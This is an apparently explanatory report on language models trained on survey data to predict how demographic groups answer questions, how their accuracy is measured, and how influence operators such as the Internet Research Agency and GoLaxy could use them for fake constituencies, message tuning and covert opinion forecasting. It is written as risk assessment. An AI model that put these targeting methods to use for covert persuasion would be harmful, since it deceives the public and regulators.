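# Group-response models and influence operations: assessing the dual-use risk

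## What group-response models are and how they could be misused

A group-response model is a language model trained on recorded survey answers to predict how a described group of people will respond to a question or message. Pollsters and social scientists can use one to test a questionnaire before they pay for interviews. The same predictions could help someone pass off invented citizens as real ones, tailor propaganda to its audience, or gauge, without running a poll, how a foreign public would react to a decision.

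Take a question that pollsters have put to Americans: how likely is it these days that a woman will lose out on a job or promotion to a man who is no better qualified? Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, use it as their worked example. The model takes in a description of a group, such as people living in the American South, together with the question and its lettered answers. It returns a probability for each letter. Together these form a predicted response distribution, the share of the group that chooses each possible answer. If the user changes the group and leaves the question alone, the probabilities move. With invented figures, two queries might come back like this:

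| Answer | People in the South | People in the Northeast |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 25% | 33% |
| Somewhat likely | 40% | 42% |
| Not very likely | 22% | 16% |
| Very unlikely | 10% | 6% |
| Refused | 3% | 3% |

In this form, the model outputs a row of numbers, so an operator who wants a letter or a post also needs a general text generator.

During training, the developers know the true shares because the survey recorded them. Suh and colleagues score each prediction by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the real distribution. For every answer, they multiply the real share by the logarithm of the real share over the predicted one, then add up the results. If 33% of Northeasterners say "very likely" and the model predicts 5%, that answer adds about 0.62 to the score. A prediction of 30% would add about 0.03. Training lowers the total, which rises most when the model predicts far too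 small a share for an answer many people give. A model that learned only each group's most common answer would fail to capture the disagreement within the group.

Other developers train on one respondent at a time. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, a general language model, to predict a single answer from a person's profile and a question. The purpose was to supplement real interviews. Such output is a synthetic respondent when someone presents or uses it as one person's survey answers. Models of this kind can be small. The four in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) have at most 4 billion parameters, small enough for a good laptop, and were trained on large surveys that include the World Values Survey, which covers many countries.

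### From prompting to training

The first attempts to make a language model stand in for a sample of people date from 2022. In August of that year, *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) described reruns of four earlier human-subject studies in which the researchers varied only the surname and title of each simulated participant. In three of the four, larger models gave more faithful results. A month later, Argyle, Busby and colleagues released *Out of One, Many* (2022), which most later work cites and which a political science journal published in 2023. They wrote a first-person backstory for each real respondent in American election surveys, with details such as race, age, party and church attendance, and had OpenAI's GPT-3 complete a sentence about how that person had voted. They called the results "silicon samples".

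In aggregate, GPT-3 closely matched the survey, giving Mitt Romney an average probability of 39.1% for 2012, against 40.4% among respondents. But its predicted vote matched the respondent's for 97% of strong partisans and only 53% to 62% of pure independents, depending on the election, which is close to chance. Much of the early success therefore came from people whose party label already predicts their vote. Argyle and colleagues also asked 2,873 people to judge short word lists describing Democrats and Republicans. The judges thought humans had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's, which cost $29 to generate. The authors warned that models this accurate could help someone target groups for misinformation and manipulation.

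Persona prompting means asking a general model, without further training, to answer as a described person or group. The prompt can state a trait as an earlier survey answer, a line of autobiography, or an instruction to answer as if one lived in the South. Suh and colleagues summarise the recurring faults that researchers had found in this approach by 2025. The models leaned towards the views of wealthy and educated Americans, stereotyped less represented groups, and gave too little variety within a group. Their remedy, training on the survey results themselves, cut the error by up to 46% compared with the best alternatives they tried.

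That comparison used the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models, which general systems have since far surpassed. For *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026), researchers prompted current models, including Claude Fable 5.2, for the answer distributions of twenty groups in a single call, and in one condition gave them no survey answers. The advantage that training had over prompting in 2025 may not hold against current models.

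Simulating one real person is different from simulating a group. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each and then had a model answer survey questions as each of them. The simulations matched the person's own answer 72.8% of the time when given interviews and survey answers, but only 60.4% when given demographics alone, which is hardly better than always guessing the sample's most common answer. A synthetic respondent built from demographics is therefore best treated as a plausible member of a group, not a reliable prediction of any particular member's answers. *Aplaud* (2026) also addresses the simulation of individuals, predicting a person's answers to new questions from their earlier ones. Simulating an individual requires data about that person,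 so it raises greater privacy and impersonation concerns than a group-response model does.

A group-response model also differs from a malicious AI swarm, which *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines as a set of agents that keeps persistent identities and memory, coordinates towards shared goals while varying its tone, adapts in real time to human responses, works with little human oversight, and can operate across platforms. A group-response model has no accounts and posts nothing. It could at most be a component of a swarm, forecasting reactions before the agents post, while the swarm itself adapts to reactions afterwards. Swarms with all these abilities were still emerging in October 2026, according to *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026).

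### Influence operations, advocacy and advertising

An influence operation is an organised attempt to shape opinion or behaviour that hides who is behind it. Definitions differ slightly on how much concealment matters. The 2026 paper *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* covers only efforts that rely at least partly on covert activity. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's account of abuse of its Claude models, emphasises the intent to deceive or covertly influence and treats concealment as typical. Concealment is the more practical test because investigators can often find out who signed a message but can seldom prove what the sender intended.

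Anthropic gives the example of an actor who creates a hundred accounts that seem to belong to ordinary citizens and has them all push one political view for a week. This is astroturfing, which means making paid or centrally directed support look like the spontaneous view of ordinary people. When the invented people are presented as a real group of citizens with a shared demand, they form a fake constituency.

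Open advocacy and declared political advertising use many of the same techniques as influence operations. A trade union may organise opinion from the centre by urging its members to write to parliament, and a party may pay for advertisements worded differently for pensioners and students. But the audience can see who is speaking and discount the message accordingly. A campaign could therefore use a group-response model to choose the wording of a labelled advertisement without running an influence operation, though its queries to the model might look exactly like those from an influence operation.

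The hard case is a real association that supplies its members with AI-written letters. Suppose a tenants' association with 5,000 members has a language model draft 5,000 differently worded letters to the city council. If each member reads a letter, agrees with it and sends it under their own name, this is advocacy with a better form letter. Schroeder and colleagues themselves allow that such tools, with clear disclosure and no impersonation, might help people who lack the time or the language to take part. The campaign becomes astroturfing if the association signs for members who never agreed, if the letters recount experiences nobody had, or if a hidden sponsor directs it. Even without these abuses, the varied wording is a problem because it leads the council to suppose that each member wrote their own letter. Telling the council how the letters were produced would remove most of this problem.

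A dispute in California lies close to this line. A regional air-quality regulator received more than 20,000 comments against a proposed phase-out of gas appliances, and GovTech carried a report, based on public records, that they came from CiviClick, a company selling an AI-powered advocacy platform. The consultant who ran the campaign is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the local gas utility, according to Canary Media. The regulator's board rejected the rule 7 to 5. When staff checked with a sample of the senders, at least three said they had not written, according to a campaigners' statement in CleanTechnica (2026). Three denials justify an inquiry, but they are weak evidence of how many of the 20,000 comments were genuine, and Planning Magazine writes only that the platform "may have helped generate" the emails. A campaign of this kind does not need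 a group-response model, because a general text generator can write the letters.

### The Breakout Scale

Investigators commonly rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which the researcher Ben Nimmo first published in 2020. He explains it in an essay in *Perspectives for Influence Operations Investigators* (Smith, Bateman and Jackson, 2022). The investigator asks how many communities encounter the operation's content and how many platforms it appears on. A community is a self-defined group of like-minded people who share a source of news or other content, and platforms include newspapers and celebrities' statements.

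| Category | What the operation has achieved |
|---|---|
| One | One platform, one community |
| Two | Several platforms without breaking out of the original community, or several communities on one platform |
| Three | Several platforms, and several communities on each |
| Four | Mainstream media report the content uncritically |
| Five | Celebrities, including politicians, amplify it |
| Six | It causes, or credibly threatens, a direct effect on policy, diplomacy or events in the real world |

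An operation can skip categories. Nimmo describes one that posted forged documents on more than 300 platforms and forums, usually without getting a response. It went straight from Category Two to Category Five when a British party leader unveiled papers it had leaked. The scale measures only potential impact. An operation has to be seen to succeed, but many people may see it without changing their minds. Most of the content in Anthropic's 2026 cases drew little or no authentic engagement.

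The scale works best for operations that seek a wide audience, and *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that it falls short for those that do not, such as fake personas built to gain a place in a community. Forged letters to a regulator are even harder to rate. Their spread suggests Category One, because they reach only one office, but they belong in Category Six if they change the rule. An operator who only queries a model about public opinion publishes nothing for an investigator to rate.

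### Three routes to misuse and the question for an assessor

The first route is the fake constituency, in which an operator uses predicted answers to give invented supporters the mixture of views that real members of a group would hold, including the dissent and indifference that a crude forgery leaves out. The second is message tuning, in which the operator chooses or rewrites a message for each group according to its predicted response and discards weak versions before any real person sees them. The third is covert opinion forecasting, in which a government or company predicts how a public would react to an event such as a border closure or a price rise, without commissioning a poll that might reveal its interest.

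Each of these has a legitimate counterpart in survey design, public-health messaging or policy planning. This makes the technology dual-use, meaning that it can bring substantial benefit and can also serve harmful ends. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) illustrate this in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* with a simulation of an immigrant population, which officials could use to design better services or to find the enforcement strategy that drives out the most people. Luo and colleagues add that a simulation can also do harm unintentionally, when a policymaker trusts output that nobody has properly validated.

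Calling a model dual-use settles very little, since a census table is dual-use too. It is more informative to assess marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a procedure for doing this for general models with open weights, meaning parameters that anyone can download, run and alter. The assessor identifies the threat and the likely actors, describes the existing risk and defences without the model, looks for evidence of what the model adds, considers how easily defenders could respond, and states the remaining uncertainties. The results can differ sharply between threats. Kapoor and colleagues found low marginal risk in automated searches for software vulnerabilities, where attackers already had good tools, and considerable risk in sexual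 images made without consent, where open models let non-experts target specific people. Of the seven earlier misuse studies they examined, six were incomplete by this standard.

How much a group-response model would add to an influence operation depends heavily on what operators can already use. A fair baseline includes published survey tables, commissioned polls, trial runs on live audiences, and persona prompting of the best general models. Operators already use such material. For example, the sellers of one election-manipulation platform that Anthropic shut out had profiled Malaysian voters from census and electoral data. Releasing a group-response model might also give operators more privacy. Anthropic can sometimes catch an operation while operators are still planning it on Claude, but no company can monitor a model running on an operator's own computer. However, existing general models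 with open weights offer the same privacy.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure does not weigh risk against benefit or consider what is lost by withholding a model. Someone deciding on a release has to do both, by comparing what this particular model adds to an operator's existing capabilities with what it gives legitimate users. It may add little for an operator who already has a frontier model and survey tables, but it could add more for one who wants to run thousands of cheap, unobserved queries about groups that published tables don't report separately.

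## Measuring how well a model predicts a group's opinions

An operator can query a model cheaply and unobserved about groups that no published table covers, but the answers are of little use if they are wrong. An assessor therefore needs to know how accurate the model is for each group. An average score can mislead, because a model may score well by learning how Americans in general answer a question while learning almost nothing about how groups of Americans differ.

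### How developers train a model on survey results

The main training set in the published research is SubPOP, which Suh and colleagues released with their 2025 paper. It contains 3,362 multiple-choice questions. The 3,229 used for training come from the American Trends Panel, a regular survey by the Pew Research Center. The 133 used only for testing come from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs. For each Pew question, the developers calculated how each of 22 groups had answered, which gives about 70,000 pairs of a group and its response distribution. Each group is defined by a single trait, such as being Republican, being Hindu or having an income under $30,000, so the data doesn't cover combinations such as Hindu Republicans.

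Each training prompt states the trait as an answer to an earlier survey question, such as where in the country the respondent lives, and then asks the opinion question. The developers read the predicted shares off the probabilities that the model gives to A, B, C and so on as the next token, or piece of text. They then adjust the model to lower this quantity:

loss = average over all pairs of Σ h(a) · log( h(a) / m(a) )

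Here h(a) is the share of the real group that chose answer a, m(a) is the share the model predicts, and the sum runs over the answers to one question. This is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, in its forward direction, which weights each answer by its human share. If the answers were weighted by the model's shares instead, an answer that the model gave almost no probability would add almost nothing to the loss, however many people had chosen it. The forward divergence is also the sum of a term that depends only on the survey, which training cannot change, and the term −Σ h(a) · log m(a). Lowering the loss therefore means making the respondents' recorded answers more probable, which is how developers ordinarily train language models.

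In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used nearly the same method for whole countries. Their data came from the 2017–2022 round of the World Values Survey and covered 65 countries with more than 1,000 respondents each. Each prompt asks how someone from a particular country, such as Andorra, would answer a survey question, such as one about interest in politics. They rescaled the model's raw scores for the first token of each answer option to add up to one, then trained the model to minimise the same divergence from the real national shares. Both teams used LoRA, which makes training much more efficient by adjusting only a small set of added parameters.

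Reading opinions from the first token has known weaknesses. Untrained models often favour an option because of its letter or its place in the list, and the probabilities may not match what the model would write in a full answer. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) compared several ways of extracting answers and found that agreement with real individuals varied strongly between them. Reported accuracy therefore depends on both the model and the extraction method, so an assessor comparing two models has to use the same method for both.

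### Scoring a prediction

For testing, Suh and colleagues switch to the Wasserstein distance, which counts how far answers must move along the scale to turn the prediction into the truth. Suppose a group divides as follows on a three-point question:

| | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real share | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Predicted share | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Real running total | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
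| Predicted running total | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Gap between running totals | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The gaps add up to 0.2 because the prediction puts a tenth of the group at the wrong end of the scale, and correcting it means moving that tenth two steps. Dividing by the number of steps between the two ends, here two, gives a normalised distance of 0.1. A distance of 0 is a perfect prediction, and 1 means that everyone gave one extreme answer while the model predicted the other. If the model had predicted 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 instead, the misplaced tenth would be only one step from its correct position, and the distance would fall to 0.05. Total variation distance, a simpler measure, counts the misplaced share but ignores how far it must move, so it would be 0.1 in both cases.

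The formula that Suh and colleagues print omits the final division, so applied literally to this example it gives 0.2. Their reported scores, however, are almost certainly normalised to run from 0 to 1. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.582 for a uniform guess, which gives every option the same share, on 59 four-option questions from one of the Pew surveys that Suh and colleagues also used. That figure must be in raw steps, because a uniform guess cannot miss by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Dividing it by three gives 0.194, close to the 0.178 that Suh and colleagues report for a uniform guess across their wider set. Anyone comparing scores between papers should first check whether they are normalised.

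### What training achieved

The main test used OpinionQA, a collection of about 500 contentious questions from 14 Pew surveys that SubPOP leaves out. The second used the 133 General Social Survey questions. These are the average distances over 22 groups for Llama-3-70B, the largest model in the study:

| | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Prompted, no survey training | 0.138 | 0.160 |
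| Trained on SubPOP | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Human sampling floor | 0.031 | 0.033 |

The floor reflects the survey's own noise. To estimate it, the developers redrew each group's respondents at random 1,000 times and measured how much the redrawn answers differed from the original ones. No model can be expected to do better than the floor, because even a fresh sample of real people would differ from the original answers by about as much.

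Training reduced the error on OpinionQA from 0.138 to 0.094, closing about 41% of the gap to the floor (0.044 of a possible 0.107). On the General Social Survey questions, it closed about 50% of the gap. The remaining error on OpinionQA is still roughly three times the floor. On a yes-or-no question, a distance of 0.094 means missing the group's true share by more than nine percentage points, which is inaccurate for a poll but much better than knowing nothing about the group's opinion.

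In the averages that Suh and colleagues tabulate, training lowers the distance by 32% to 42% compared with the best prompt for the same model, which is less than the advertised reduction of up to 46%. A figure near 46% appears elsewhere in the paper as the average share of the gap to the floor that training closed for their smallest model. These are different measures, so a release document should state which one it uses.

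Model size mattered less than the form of the training data. After training, Mistral-7B, with a tenth of the parameters, had an error of 0.096 on OpinionQA, against 0.094 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama. The gap was wider on the General Social Survey (0.115 against 0.096). When the developers trained Llama-2-7B on only each group's most popular answer, its error was 0.163, slightly better than the 0.173 it had with prompting. Training it on the full response distributions reduced the error to 0.106. *AlignSurvey* (2025) similarly trained three small open models on survey tasks and roughly halved their Wasserstein distance.

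More data would improve predictions, but slowly. Training on a random quarter of SubPOP gave 72% to 78% of the improvement from the full dataset. Suh and colleagues extrapolate that Mistral-7B would need 25 times as much data to reach 0.07, which is still more than twice the floor. That is about 80,000 questions, which Pew would need more than 60 years to collect at its rate of some 20 surveys a year with around 60 usable questions in each. Large gains would therefore have to come from pooling many organisations' surveys or from a better method.

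### New topics and new groups

The gun questions in OpinionQA test whether a model can do more than recall its training questions, because SubPOP contains no survey devoted to guns. After training on SubPOP, Llama-2-7B improved from 0.191 to 0.145 on these questions. On trust in science, a subject close to several surveys in the training data, it improved from 0.159 to 0.053. Training therefore helps on a new topic, but on this evidence it helps less than on a familiar one.

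The results for groups absent from the training data are more encouraging for pollsters. The training data included no age groups, yet training reduced the error for people under 30 from 0.185 to 0.096. Across the four age bands, it closed an average of 44.7% of the gap to the floor, about as much as for the groups Llama-2-7B was trained on. The error fell less for some small groups, such as Orthodox Christians, for whom it dropped only from 0.221 to 0.180. Some of the new groups should also be easier to predict because they are similar to groups in the training data, as "very conservative" is to "conservative".

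Cao and colleagues made the test harder by holding out both countries and questions. They trained on 46 countries and 150 questions, then tested on African and middle-income countries outside that set, using both old and new questions. Training always helped. The average distance for the instruction-following version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 fell from 0.136 to 0.067. The benefit was smaller when the question was new. For African countries, the error after training was 0.060 on questions seen in training and 0.080 on unseen ones. They concluded that even their best models struggled with unseen questions, and cautioned against using any of them to simulate surveys yet.

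### How much the named group matters

Cao and colleagues also ran a control that every assessor should copy. They replaced the country in each test prompt with another chosen at random and scored the prediction against the original country's answers. This should have ruined the model's performance if training had mainly taught it about particular countries. But the same Llama model scored 0.076 with the wrong country in the prompt, keeping almost nine-tenths of its improvement. Across all seven models in the study, about 60% to 90% of the improvement remained, so most of what they had learned was how people anywhere tend to answer survey questions. For African countries and unseen questions together, naming the right country improved the Llama's score by only 0.002.

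Suh and colleagues found clearer signs of group knowledge in their American data. They compared each group's real answers with the predictions for every other group on the same trait. Real people with similar levels of education answer more alike than people with very different levels. The trained model's predictions reproduced this pattern, even for four education levels that were not in its training data, but the prompted model's did not. This is good evidence that the trained model responds to the group in the prompt, though it does not show how much of the model's accuracy depends on the group.

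Stating an identity can have very little effect on an untrained model's predictions. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) gave Mistral-7B 169 identities, each combining two traits, such as an age band and a party. Replacing the whole identity moved the predicted answers towards the right group's answers by less than 2% of the model's total error. On one illustrative question, the real gap between people under 30 and people aged 50 to 64 was 11 points, but swapping the identity changed the prediction by 1.7 points. For an instruction-tuned version of the same model, the movement was only slightly larger, at 3.9% of total error.

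Robbani then compared the model with a method that ignores who is being asked and averages the other groups' real answers to the same question. For combinations of age and party, this group-blind average was off by 0.133 raw scale steps, while the model was off by 0.300. The comparison is not quite fair to the model, because the average requires a survey that has already asked the question. Suh and colleagues did not report how SubPOP compares with such an average, so it remains unclear how successful it would look by that standard. An operator who wants to treat groups differently needs to know how their opinions differ, which a group-blind average does not predict. Robbani also tested whether the model ranked the groups correctly on each question. The correlation with the true ranking was between 0.06 and 0.11, while a perfect method could have reached more than 0.8.

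Mistral-7B is a small model from 2023, so these figures are weak evidence about current systems. Newer models tend to err in the opposite direction. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, gave GPT-6.1-Sol, an OpenAI model, the demographic and political profiles of real respondents and had it answer 14 policy questions as each of them. Party explained 7.6 times as much of the variation in the model's answers as in the real respondents' answers. Within each party, the spread of simulated opinion was only 41% of the real spread. The simulated respondents followed party lines too closely, whereas many real voters hold a few views that do not fit their party.

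### Two ways to ask, and two kinds of model

Some of the disagreement between studies comes from mixing up two tasks. In one, the model repeatedly answers as a single person, and the researcher adds up the answers. In the other, the researcher asks the model directly what share of the group would choose each option. Grief-Albert and colleagues compared the two tasks on the same 59 economic questions, using three pairs of open models. Each pair had a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and a post-trained version, which has also learned to behave as an assistant.

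Base models were better than assistants at answering as individuals. Among the 32-billion-parameter Olmo models, the base version missed by 0.443 raw steps and the assistant by 0.643, which was worse than the uniform guess. The assistants repeatedly wrote very similar answers and exaggerated the differences between groups about twofold. When the same two models were asked for the shares directly, the assistant missed by 0.347 and the base model by 0.460. Claude Opus 4.6, the only frontier model in the comparison, missed by 0.267 on this task.

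That last figure allows a rough comparison between training and plain prompting. Dividing it by three converts it to the 0-to-1 scale and gives 0.089. On questions from the same Pew survey, the SubPOP-trained Mistral-7B scored 0.077 and the two smaller Llama models 0.087. The two studies used different sets of groups and slightly different questions, so the small difference between these scores means little. But the comparison suggests that a general model available to any paying customer in 2026 had reached about the accuracy that survey training gave small open models in 2025. A release like SubPOP may therefore add almost no accuracy on questions of this kind for an operator who can use a frontier model without getting caught.

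### Accuracy for groups and accuracy for people

A model can accurately predict the share of a group that gives each answer while assigning the answers to the wrong people, since errors in opposite directions cancel. It can also predict individuals' answers well but get the shares wrong. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash predict the vaccine attitudes of 340 respondents to the 2022 General Social Survey from six traits. None of the three was its maker's strongest model.

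The models' predicted distributions of answers were far from the real one. Among respondents, 70% agreed that vaccines were safe, 26% were neutral and 4% disagreed. GPT-5.4-mini predicted that everyone would agree, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted that 34% would disagree. None of the three models predicted a neutral answer for more than 5% of people. All three made larger errors on individual Republicans than on individual Democrats, and Claude's were 2.7 times as large. When Huang and Lee rewrote the profile as a formal survey record, Claude's agreement with individual answers on a second question rose, but its predicted distribution moved further from the real one. Their measure of agreement can improve merely because the predictions become more spread out, even if the average error does not shrink.

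A standard regression for ordered answers, given the same six traits, did better than most of these models. On vaccine safety, its distance from the real distribution was 0.16 raw steps, against 0.38 for the best language model. The regression learned from other respondents' answers to the same question, so this method can't be used for a question that no survey has asked. Where survey answers exist, it takes little compute and is hard to beat.

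A model can also match the share of a group that gives each answer without simulating believable individuals. When Bang and colleagues adjusted simulated answers to match the real totals within each party, the correlations between answers to different questions were still wrong. A simulated person's view on climate policy predicted their view on veterans' health care too well. An assessor concerned with invented people rather than forecasts should therefore check each person's full set of answers as well as the shares for each question.

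### Training on the wrong people

Developers don't always have a representative national survey. In *Learning from Convenience Samples*, Holtdirk, Assenmacher and colleagues (2025) simulated this problem with German data on the 2017 election. They trained small Llama models to predict how individuals had voted, first on a broad sample and then only on students, on residents of the eastern state of Thuringia, or on unemployed people. They tested every model on the whole electorate.

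With plenty of representative data, the language models and conventional classifiers performed about equally. When trained only on students, the larger Llama models recovered the national vote shares much better than the classifiers or GPT-4o without survey training, presumably because they could combine the sample with information about German politics from their earlier training. Their predictions still reflected the sample's slant. Models trained on Thuringia overestimated the Christian Democrats and underestimated the Greens, as the state's own results would suggest. Training only on the unemployed, 2% of all respondents, did not help, and GPT-4o did slightly better than the rest. A developer with a small, skewed survey can thus produce a useful model, so long as the survey is not too small.

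Data about people's behaviour is a poorer substitute. Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write character profiles from film reviews, shopping histories and unrelated surveys, and then answer as those characters. On General Social Survey questions, a prompt naming one demographic trait gave a total variation distance of 0.151. Profiles from shopping histories did worse, at 0.163, and profiles from film reviews scored 0.169, the same as a prompt with no information about the group. Much of the error came from guessing which group a reviewer or shopper belonged to, and results improved substantially when the researchers knew the true demographics. Profiles built from answers to the target survey itself worked best, especially for small groups. An operator who has scraped behavioural data but no survey of the target population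 is therefore less able to predict its opinions than it may seem.

### Smaller groups, combined traits and old data

The error differs widely between groups, which the averages above don't show. On OpinionQA, the trained Llama-3-70B's error was 0.078 for Southerners, 0.144 for Muslims and 0.157 for Hindus. Part of the measured error for small groups is sampling noise, because the survey's record of their opinions can come from only a few dozen people. Muslims made up 0.7% of respondents in one of the Pew surveys, and their sampling floor is 0.089, against 0.012 for White respondents. Even so, training closed only about a quarter of the gap to the floor for Hindus.

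Combining traits makes this worse. Four regions, four age bands, six levels of education and four party labels make 384 combinations, so a survey of 5,000 people would have an average of 13 in each. If half of such a group really supports a policy, a sample of 13 will typically miss by about 14 points in either direction. That leaves almost no data for the developer to train on or the assessor to test against. The model will still return percentages for Midwestern graduates under 30 who vote Republican, but nobody, including an operator, can tell from one ordinary survey whether those percentages are right.

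Knowing the opinions of two groups doesn't tell you the opinions of people who belong to both. If 60% of Catholics and 60% of Hispanic people favour a measure, the share among Hispanic Catholics could be well above or well below 60%. Suh and colleagues trained on one trait at a time and list such intersections among their open questions. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) uses combinations of background traits from the start and allows further training on a few real answers to a new question. This approach is more direct, but it needs respondents with the right combinations. For these cases, a language model would have to outperform multilevel regression, a conventional method that estimates a small group's opinion partly from larger groups that share its traits.

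Prompted models have predicted small groups' opinions poorly, even when a single trait defined the group. Morris (2025), in *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, compared answers simulated with several OpenAI models to a survey of 1,500 American adults. The best model, GPT-4o-mini, missed the overall shares for Donald Trump's approval by an average of 4 points and the shares within demographic groups by 8. It predicted 85% disapproval among Black respondents, but the survey found 70%. A sample of this size would normally include fewer than 200 Black adults, for a margin of error of about 7 points, which is too small to explain the difference. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* reports a typical error of more than 10 points for subgroups. Verasight published both reports and sells access to human survey panels, so it has an interest in the outcome, and the models it tested are old. Its figures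 are more useful for showing where errors are likely than for estimating how well current models perform.

The remaining problem is the age of the survey data. Suh and colleagues finished SubPOP in early 2025, and many of its questions concern the pandemic or the first years of the Biden administration. Opinions have changed since then, and they did not test whether the model could track those changes. Old questions can also make a model look better than it is, because the published results may have been in its pretraining text. They can also make it look worse. Grief-Albert and colleagues scored models whose training text ran to 2024 or 2025 against answers that Pew collected in 2019, so a model that had correctly learned of a change in opinion would have lost points for it.

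The clearest failure on a new issue comes from Morris, who asked about limiting local zoning rules as part of the "Abundance Agenda", a proposal that became prominent after the model's training ended. Among real respondents, 28% wanted to limit the rules, 43% wanted to keep them and 29% didn't know. The simulated respondents split 59% to 41% in favour of limits, and none were unsure. The model put the wrong side ahead and missed the most useful fact, that many people had not formed an opinion.

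### Tests to run before a release

The assessor should first examine the error for each group separately, on questions and groups that the developer kept out of training. Reworded duplicates of training questions can spoil this test, so Suh and colleagues compared the meaning of training and test questions by computer and inspected the closest pairs by hand. Each group's error should be reported with its sampling floor and number of respondents. Where a group has fewer than about 100 respondents, a single survey can rarely show whether the model is accurate, and the assessor should record its accuracy as "unknown". Pooling several surveys, or paying for extra interviews with a few small groups of special concern, can sometimes provide enough data.

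The assessor then runs the same questions with the wrong group in the prompt and records how much worse the predictions become. If they hardly change, the model is mostly predicting how people in general answer, even if its average score is high. The assessor should also check whether the model ranks groups correctly within each question, because an operator choosing whom to approach cares more about the order than the exact percentages.

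The third test should use questions from polls taken after the survey data ended and after the underlying language model finished training. It should include issues that do not divide neatly along party lines and keep "Don't know" among the options. Twenty or thirty such questions will not give a precise estimate, but they will reveal a failure like the one on zoning, and they are the closest match to what someone using the model for forecasting would ask. Predicting which message will persuade a group is a separate ability that none of these tests measures.

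These scores mean little without baselines. One should be the strongest publicly available general model at the time, asked directly what share of the group would give each answer. It should be tested with several wordings of the prompt, because wording can change the score. In Suh and colleagues' results, Llama-3-70B scored from 0.138 to 0.209 depending on how the prompt described the group. Another baseline should be a simple statistical method. If survey answers to the question exist, that means a regression on the same traits and the group-blind average. If not, the group's published answers to the most similar earlier question will do.

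Suppose a new model's predictions are off by 0.08 on average and a prompted frontier model's by 0.085. Releasing the new model then adds little accuracy overall, and any case for restricting it would have to be based on price or privacy. If the new model is off by 0.09 for small religious minorities where the frontier model is off by 0.16, and the samples are large enough to trust the difference, the release adds a real ability to predict those groups' opinions. The assessor should list the groups for which this is true and use the list when judging each kind of misuse.

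## Establishing what documented influence operations already do

If a new model predicts some groups better than existing tools do, an assessor still has to ask whether it would help people who run influence operations. That depends on how these people choose and address their audiences now. AI companies, platforms, researchers and journalists have exposed enough operations to give a fair picture, although what they could see varied widely from case to case.

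### Targeting groups before language models

Influence operators targeted particular groups of Americans well before language models could help them. Around the 2016 US election, staff of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company in St Petersburg, posed online as Black activists, Texan separatists, gun owners and Muslims, among others. The US Senate Intelligence Committee later found that they had targeted Black Americans more than any other group. Swed and Giemza, in *Elections, AI, and Influence Campaigns*, put the workforce at hundreds of people, who ran bots and fake accounts on several platforms.

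The agency's staff read what Americans posted, bought advertisements through Facebook's ordinary targeting tools and watched which posts people shared, all without a model trained on surveys. These methods are still available and cost little, so they belong in any baseline. The main change since 2016 is that one person with a chatbot can now write what used to take many people.

### Profiling the target population

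The most ambitious profiling on record appears in papers from GoLaxy, a company in Beijing. In April 2025 a colleague sent Brett Goldstein, a former US government technologist now at Vanderbilt University, a link to 399 pages of what seemed to be the company's internal documents. He studied them with Brett Benson, a political scientist also at Vanderbilt, and The Record interviewed both for *The GoLaxy papers*. According to the files, the company kept dossiers on at least 117 members of Congress, all of them Republicans by The Record's account, about 2,000 other prominent Americans, and thousands of influencers on the political right. GoLaxy scraped millions of data points from social media, built psychological profiles from them, and used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to run fake personas suited to each target.

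Goldstein contrasts this with his own work a decade earlier, when he sorted people into clusters by region, race, sex, politics and income, and 10 or 20 variables counted as good enough. A group-response model takes that older approach. An operator that really can profile individuals has less use for predictions about groups such as white men in the Midwest, although it might still want them for the many people it has no profile of.

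It is less clear how much of this GoLaxy put into practice. A Lawfare podcast with Goldstein and Benson as guests connects the company's "Smart Propaganda System" to the 2020 protests in Hong Kong and Taiwan's 2024 election. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) says more cautiously that GoLaxy "seems to be" using generative AI for operations in both places. DeepSeek dates only from 2023, so any work in Hong Kong in 2020 must have relied on other tools. GoLaxy denied the allegations when The New York Times asked about the papers, and did not answer The Record. Around the time of the Times's inquiry, pages began to disappear from its website, including a section on its relationships with government. This looks suspicious, but an innocent company might also remove pages on learning that a newspaper was about to write about it.

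Internal papers like these are good evidence of what a company collected and wanted to sell, but weaker evidence of what it did. A congressman's photograph in a slide deck shows that somebody gathered material on him, but he may never have encountered any of the personas. Nobody has published a figure for how many people the personas reached. Goldstein and Benson have since made the archive public in *The GoLaxy Documents*, so others can check their reading.

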